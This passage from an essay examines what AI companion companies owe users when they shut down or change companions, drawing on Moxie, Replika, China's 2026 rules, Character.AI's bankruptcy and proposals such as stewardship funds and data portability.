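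Some members of the public also worry about dependence. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children distressed by the loss of Moxie, then asked whether such a service should have to continue after the company closes. They were almost evenly split. Opponents pointed to business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. Supporters wanted, among other things, robots that would keep some functions without the internet.

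*"Death" of a Chatbot* goes furthest in responding to the worry about dependence. It recommends companions that present an ending as normal from the first day and encourage users to connect with other people. In its mock-ups, the companion is a cloud because people know that clouds disperse. When a user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending the relationship. It then reviews what they have learned and might prompt them to write to someone they know.

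The main evidence for this design is that users who chose to end the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure than those whose companions a company had changed or removed. This suggests the design could help, but people who chose to leave were often ready to, and users whom an app encourages to leave may not find the same closure. Nobody has tested the mock-ups on users. The paper also concedes that some people turn to companions because human relationships feel out of reach, and a prompt to message a friend would be cruel to users who have no friends.

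A company could use the proposal, like the right to leave that Weijers defends, as an excuse to drop unprofitable users. It could tell them that they have outgrown their companion. Users should therefore have the final say when the app says an ending is for their own good.

The objection defeats a duty to keep every companion running unchanged, but it is much weaker against a duty to end or change companions carefully. A company can make a necessary change and leave the rest of the relationship alone. Italy's regulator was worried about minors, and Luka could have kept adults' companions as they were while it tightened its age checks. If the whole companion has to go, temporary access to the old version gives people time, as OpenAI's users had for about six months with GPT-4o. If the old version is itself the danger, the company can't offer that access and has to rely on notice and support.

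All of this is easier if the company has planned for it. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a plan for a product's end at launch, when they still have money and users can still decide whether to get attached. The plan might include insurance that pays to keep the servers running for a while, chat formats that work on other services, or a binding commitment to release the code or hand the service to someone else. Embodied released OpenMoxie when it was already closing, and many families couldn't use it.

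The items in such a plan can conflict. Knox and colleagues, who call their analysis speculative, also think it harmful that companions have no natural endpoint. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Insurance and released code could prolong that kind of bond indefinitely. Their model for a gentler ending is the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet. Some Tamagotchis whose owners raised them well found a partner and left without dying.

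Releasing the code would let users keep their companions after the company had gone, but it would leave nobody responsible for fixing a companion that encouraged someone to harm themselves. A company planning for the end of a product would have to name who takes over that responsibility, or accept that the companion must stop when the company does.

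## What could make companies accept these duties

Planning for the end of a product costs money and reminds customers that the product may end, so companies have good reasons not to do it. Munn and Weijers nevertheless first want companies to treat the four duties as corporate social responsibility, meaning duties a company accepts voluntarily, beyond what the law requires. Industry bodies and "possibly lawmakers" could support this. If companies don't regulate themselves, governments may need what Munn and Weijers call service stewardship laws, which would make companies responsible for the emotional harm caused by ending a service.

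In the same column, Munn and Weijers write that corporations often ignore the harm they do to others until the law binds them. If that is true, it seems odd to start by asking companies to accept these duties voluntarily. Perhaps companies will behave well to avoid a law, but only if the threat of one is credible. Munn and Weijers don't say how long governments should wait before legislating, or how many careless shutdowns would show that the voluntary approach has failed.

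Goodwill is also a more plausible motive for some duties than for others. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, warning people that an interaction was about to end did no commercial harm, so a financially healthy company has little reason to withhold a warning. But telling customers prominently at sign-up that the companion may one day disappear could send them to a rival that doesn't mention it. A company that is closing for good has no future customers to impress, even though its users need its help most at that point.

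### What companies have promised so far

Three years after finishing the column, Munn and Weijers addressed users instead of companies. *AI companions can relieve loneliness* (Weijers and Munn, 2024) lists four red flags in a chatbot friend: unconditional praise, friendships that the AI can't leave, sexual content, and corporate ownership. Their example of the last was Forever Voices, which shut down without notice after police arrested its founder for setting fire to his own apartment. They wrote that users of AI friends have "scant protection" and ended with "Buyer beware."

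This advice is sensible but a poor substitute for a duty, since no customer could have foreseen the arrest. A company policy on notice might not have helped either, if nobody was left to carry it out. Cases like this need someone outside the company to hold the money or the data, which voluntary responsibility doesn't provide.

The large AI companies have since made some promises, mostly about models rather than companions. After the protests over GPT-4o, Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI retired the model. The company then announced the final shutdown only about two weeks ahead. Altman had not said how much notice he meant, so it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise.

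Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released to the public, for as long as the company exists. It gave users' attachment to particular models as one of its reasons. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, which begins to address chatbots' own interests, a question Munn and Weijers left for later. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but Anthropic hasn't promised users that it will, and stored weights don't help users who can't talk to the model.

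### Discontinued games and old tyres

Munn and Weijers base their low opinion of companies on shutdowns of online games. Electronic Arts has discontinued so many games that it keeps a general web page about them. In 2024 the publisher Ubisoft switched off the servers for The Crew, a racing game that couldn't run without them, and angry players started a campaign called Stop Killing Games. They want publishers to leave games playable when support ends, but don't ask them to run servers for ever. More than a million Europeans signed the campaign's petition to the European Commission, which must answer such petitions but needn't propose a law. After the backlash, Ubisoft added an offline mode to the game's sequel.

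So a company can change its practices without a law, but in this case it took a public campaign. Offline versions also suit games better than companions. A racing game is nearly the same offline, but most companions depend on a large model that runs on the company's servers.

Robots are a closer match. Yang and colleagues recommend that they have full functions online, fewer on a home network and a basic set with no connection. A Moxie that could only repeat stored phrases might comfort a child, but it might also be the kind of partly present companion whose loss people find hardest to get over.

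The other analogy is product stewardship, which makes producers responsible for the environmental harm a product causes over its whole life. New Zealand's scheme for tyres, for example, charges a fee on new tyres and spends the money on collecting and recycling old ones. A scheme for companions could add a small charge to each subscription and keep it in a fund that the company can't touch. When the service closed, the fund would pay to keep the servers running for some extra months, and for data export and perhaps counselling. Customers would pay most of this through higher prices, as they do with tyres. Free users would contribute nothing, though they may be just as attached to their companions.

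Defining the cost is much harder. A regulator can count dumped tyres, but grief varies hugely from one user to the next, and asking people to prove theirs would be intrusive. Grief also differs from pollution because it comes from losing something the user valued. If companions really are friends, the surest way to reduce grief is to stop people from forming the friendships, and a law that charged companies for grief would encourage them to do that. Service stewardship would work better if it charged companies for what a decent ending requires, such as notice and temporary access, and not for the grief itself.

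### China's rules against emotional dependence

In 2026 the Chinese government tried to prevent users from becoming dependent on AI companions. Its rules on "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July, cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. Work assistants and customer-service bots are exempt.

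The rules also turn part of Munn and Weijers's proposal into law. Under Article 20, a provider that stops offering a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The rules set no minimum notice period and don't mention grief support (full text translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Providers must carry out a safety assessment when new technology significantly changes a service, but the topics listed for that assessment don't include how the change will affect existing relationships. Fines range from about $1,500 to $30,000, which is trivial for a large technology company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

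Several of the largest companies withdrew their companions rather than adapt them. Tencent removed its custom characters on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen planned to remove its human-like characters on 10 July and other agents on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. ByteDance's Doubao, an app with hundreds of millions of users, removed its characters on 15 July. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that users had created more than 8 million characters on Doubao by May 2024.

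Li Linlin, a 24-year-old quoted in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and said she never got to say goodbye. Another user, surnamed Chen, told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the chats, which made her cling to the past, the kind of dependence the rules were meant to prevent. Even so, she was overcome with grief when she lost the companion. She tried to rebuild it elsewhere and paid for another version, but it never felt the same.

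Doubao kept users' data for three months, until 15 October. The technology outlet 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains that users couldn't talk to their characters during that time. They could save their chats as screenshots or shared text, and they could recreate a character on ByteDance's sister app, Maoxiang, but they couldn't transfer the original with its memories. People who recreated characters found that the voice, memory and manner of speaking were different.

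The rules don't ban companions for adults, so companies can't claim they owed users nothing because the state ended these relationships. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the reporters Song and Wen in *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026) that companies withdrew because compliance was expensive and they couldn't tell where the limits were. The phrase "continuing emotional interaction" is vague, and some companies preferred to stop rather than risk breaking the rules. Doubao's notice said only that it was adjusting product functions, according to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026).

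The companies also had time to warn users, because the government published the rules on 10 April, more than three months before they took effect. Even a company that hadn't yet decided what to do could have told users then that their companions were at risk.

The government bears some responsibility too. It could have defined its terms more clearly, or let existing adult users keep their companions for a few months while companies closed them down. If a state orders a service to stop at once, the company can't give notice, so the duty to prepare users should pass to the state. The company would still have to explain what happened and hand over the data. Munn and Weijers don't discuss this possibility, since in their account the danger comes from companies pursuing profit.

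### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it restructures or looks for a buyer. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The company told users about it the same day, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It said the service would continue for the time being but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Users could export their data or delete their accounts, and the announcement linked to support resources. This is better than most companion companies have done. But the company said only that it "intended" to notify subscribers in advance of future changes affecting paid features, and it gave free users no such assurance.

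On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Existing adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. A judge must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

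Character.AI says that the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that under the contract signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price, the seller's promises about privacy and age checks expire when the sale closes, and the buyer accepts no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move without fresh consent and frees the buyer from liability for earlier interactions.

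The bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of Character.AI, according to Cedar News' *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (2026). The attorneys general of 42 states want the buyer to be bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments. That would be good for users, who could keep their companions without giving the new owner free use of their most intimate conversations. But it wouldn't stop the buyer from changing or deleting the characters.

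Service stewardship, as Munn and Weijers sketch it, has a weakness in bankruptcy. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. A duty that belonged only to the old company could disappear in such a sale, so a stewardship law would have to transfer the duty to the buyer. Character.AI's users may keep their companions because a buyer thought their attachment was worth paying for, but a smaller app might not find a buyer.

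If there is no buyer, the money to keep the service running has to come from somewhere else. At Character.AI's rate of losses, three more months would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the buyer is paying in cash for the whole platform. 爱范儿 puts its monthly users at roughly 12 million, so this comes to a little over $2 each. No bankrupt company could find that sum easily, and Character.AI already owes money to Google and several law firms. But two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders. Setting aside one per cent of that payment would have covered the three months.

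### What the law offers users

American law doesn't require any such reserve. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's adds protections for minors. As passed, neither requires notice or help when a service ends. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, who compares the American laws with a draft of China's in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), finds that the American approach leaves users to decide what their relationships with AI should be and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Losing a companion might contribute to such a case, but the company's suicide procedure stops operating when the app shuts down.

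Yang and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act treats companions mainly as a matter of transparency. The EU's ordinary consumer law is more useful. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that makes a continuing service significantly worse must give customers reasonable advance notice and let them cancel for free unless they can keep the old version. This covers some of what Munn and Weijers ask for, but the directive wasn't written with friendship in mind, and a right to cancel is poorly suited to a user whose complaint is that the relationship is over.

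In a paper summarised by Hausfeld, Giulia Trojano argues for "rights against erasure", which are closer to what these users want and would protect them when a company alters or deletes their companion. Trojano frames these as rights to data portability, which let people take their data from one service to another. Trojano argues that they would hold companies to their promises to users, strengthen a data protection right that people rarely use, and confirm that users should have access to their data and control over it.

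A companion's data isn't enough to recreate it elsewhere, because its personality also depends on the underlying model, the system that decides which memories to bring into a conversation, and the company's safety rules. As Doubao's users found, a chat log records what the companion said but can't determine what it would say next. Some characters also come from games or films, so a right to take them elsewhere could conflict with copyright.

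Even so, portability would be useful. The Soulmate users who rebuilt their companions elsewhere would have found it easier if they'd had the character's settings and memories in a file that other services could read. China's rules already entitle users to copy their chats, but Doubao's users still had to rely on screenshots and shared text, so a law would need to specify the file format.

Yang and colleagues spread the responsibility more widely, across five parties, in a framework drawn from the Moxie survey. The company should manage its finances soundly, developers should build robots that work without the company's servers, marketers should stop implying that a companion will always be there, parents should set limits and help children cope with loss, and the government should oversee the industry. Democrats in the survey tended to blame the company and favour government action, while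 Republicans put more weight on parents and the market.

When five parties are listed as responsible, each can easily use that as an excuse to wait for the others. The framework has no rule for who must pay when the company can't. A survey of whom people blame after watching a distressing video doesn't establish who is actually at fault. Parents can prepare a child for the loss of a robot, but they can't inspect its maker's accounts, and lonely adults may have nobody in the parents' role. It would be fairer to give each duty to whoever can carry it out, usually the company, and have the government check that it does.

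The most useful part of the framework would make the end-of-product plan that Knox and colleagues recommend a legal requirement, checked before a product goes on sale. Companies might have to show insurance, money held in escrow by a third party until needed, or written arrangements for the transition. This would have helped in cases like Forever Voices, because the money and the plan would not have depended on the founder. It would also make companions more expensive to launch, which would be hardest for small companies. Large companies could easily afford it, but as China's experience shows, they may prefer to drop their companions when the rules become a burden. A requirement that grows with the number of users would let a small company start cheaply and build up its reserve as more people come to depend on its product.
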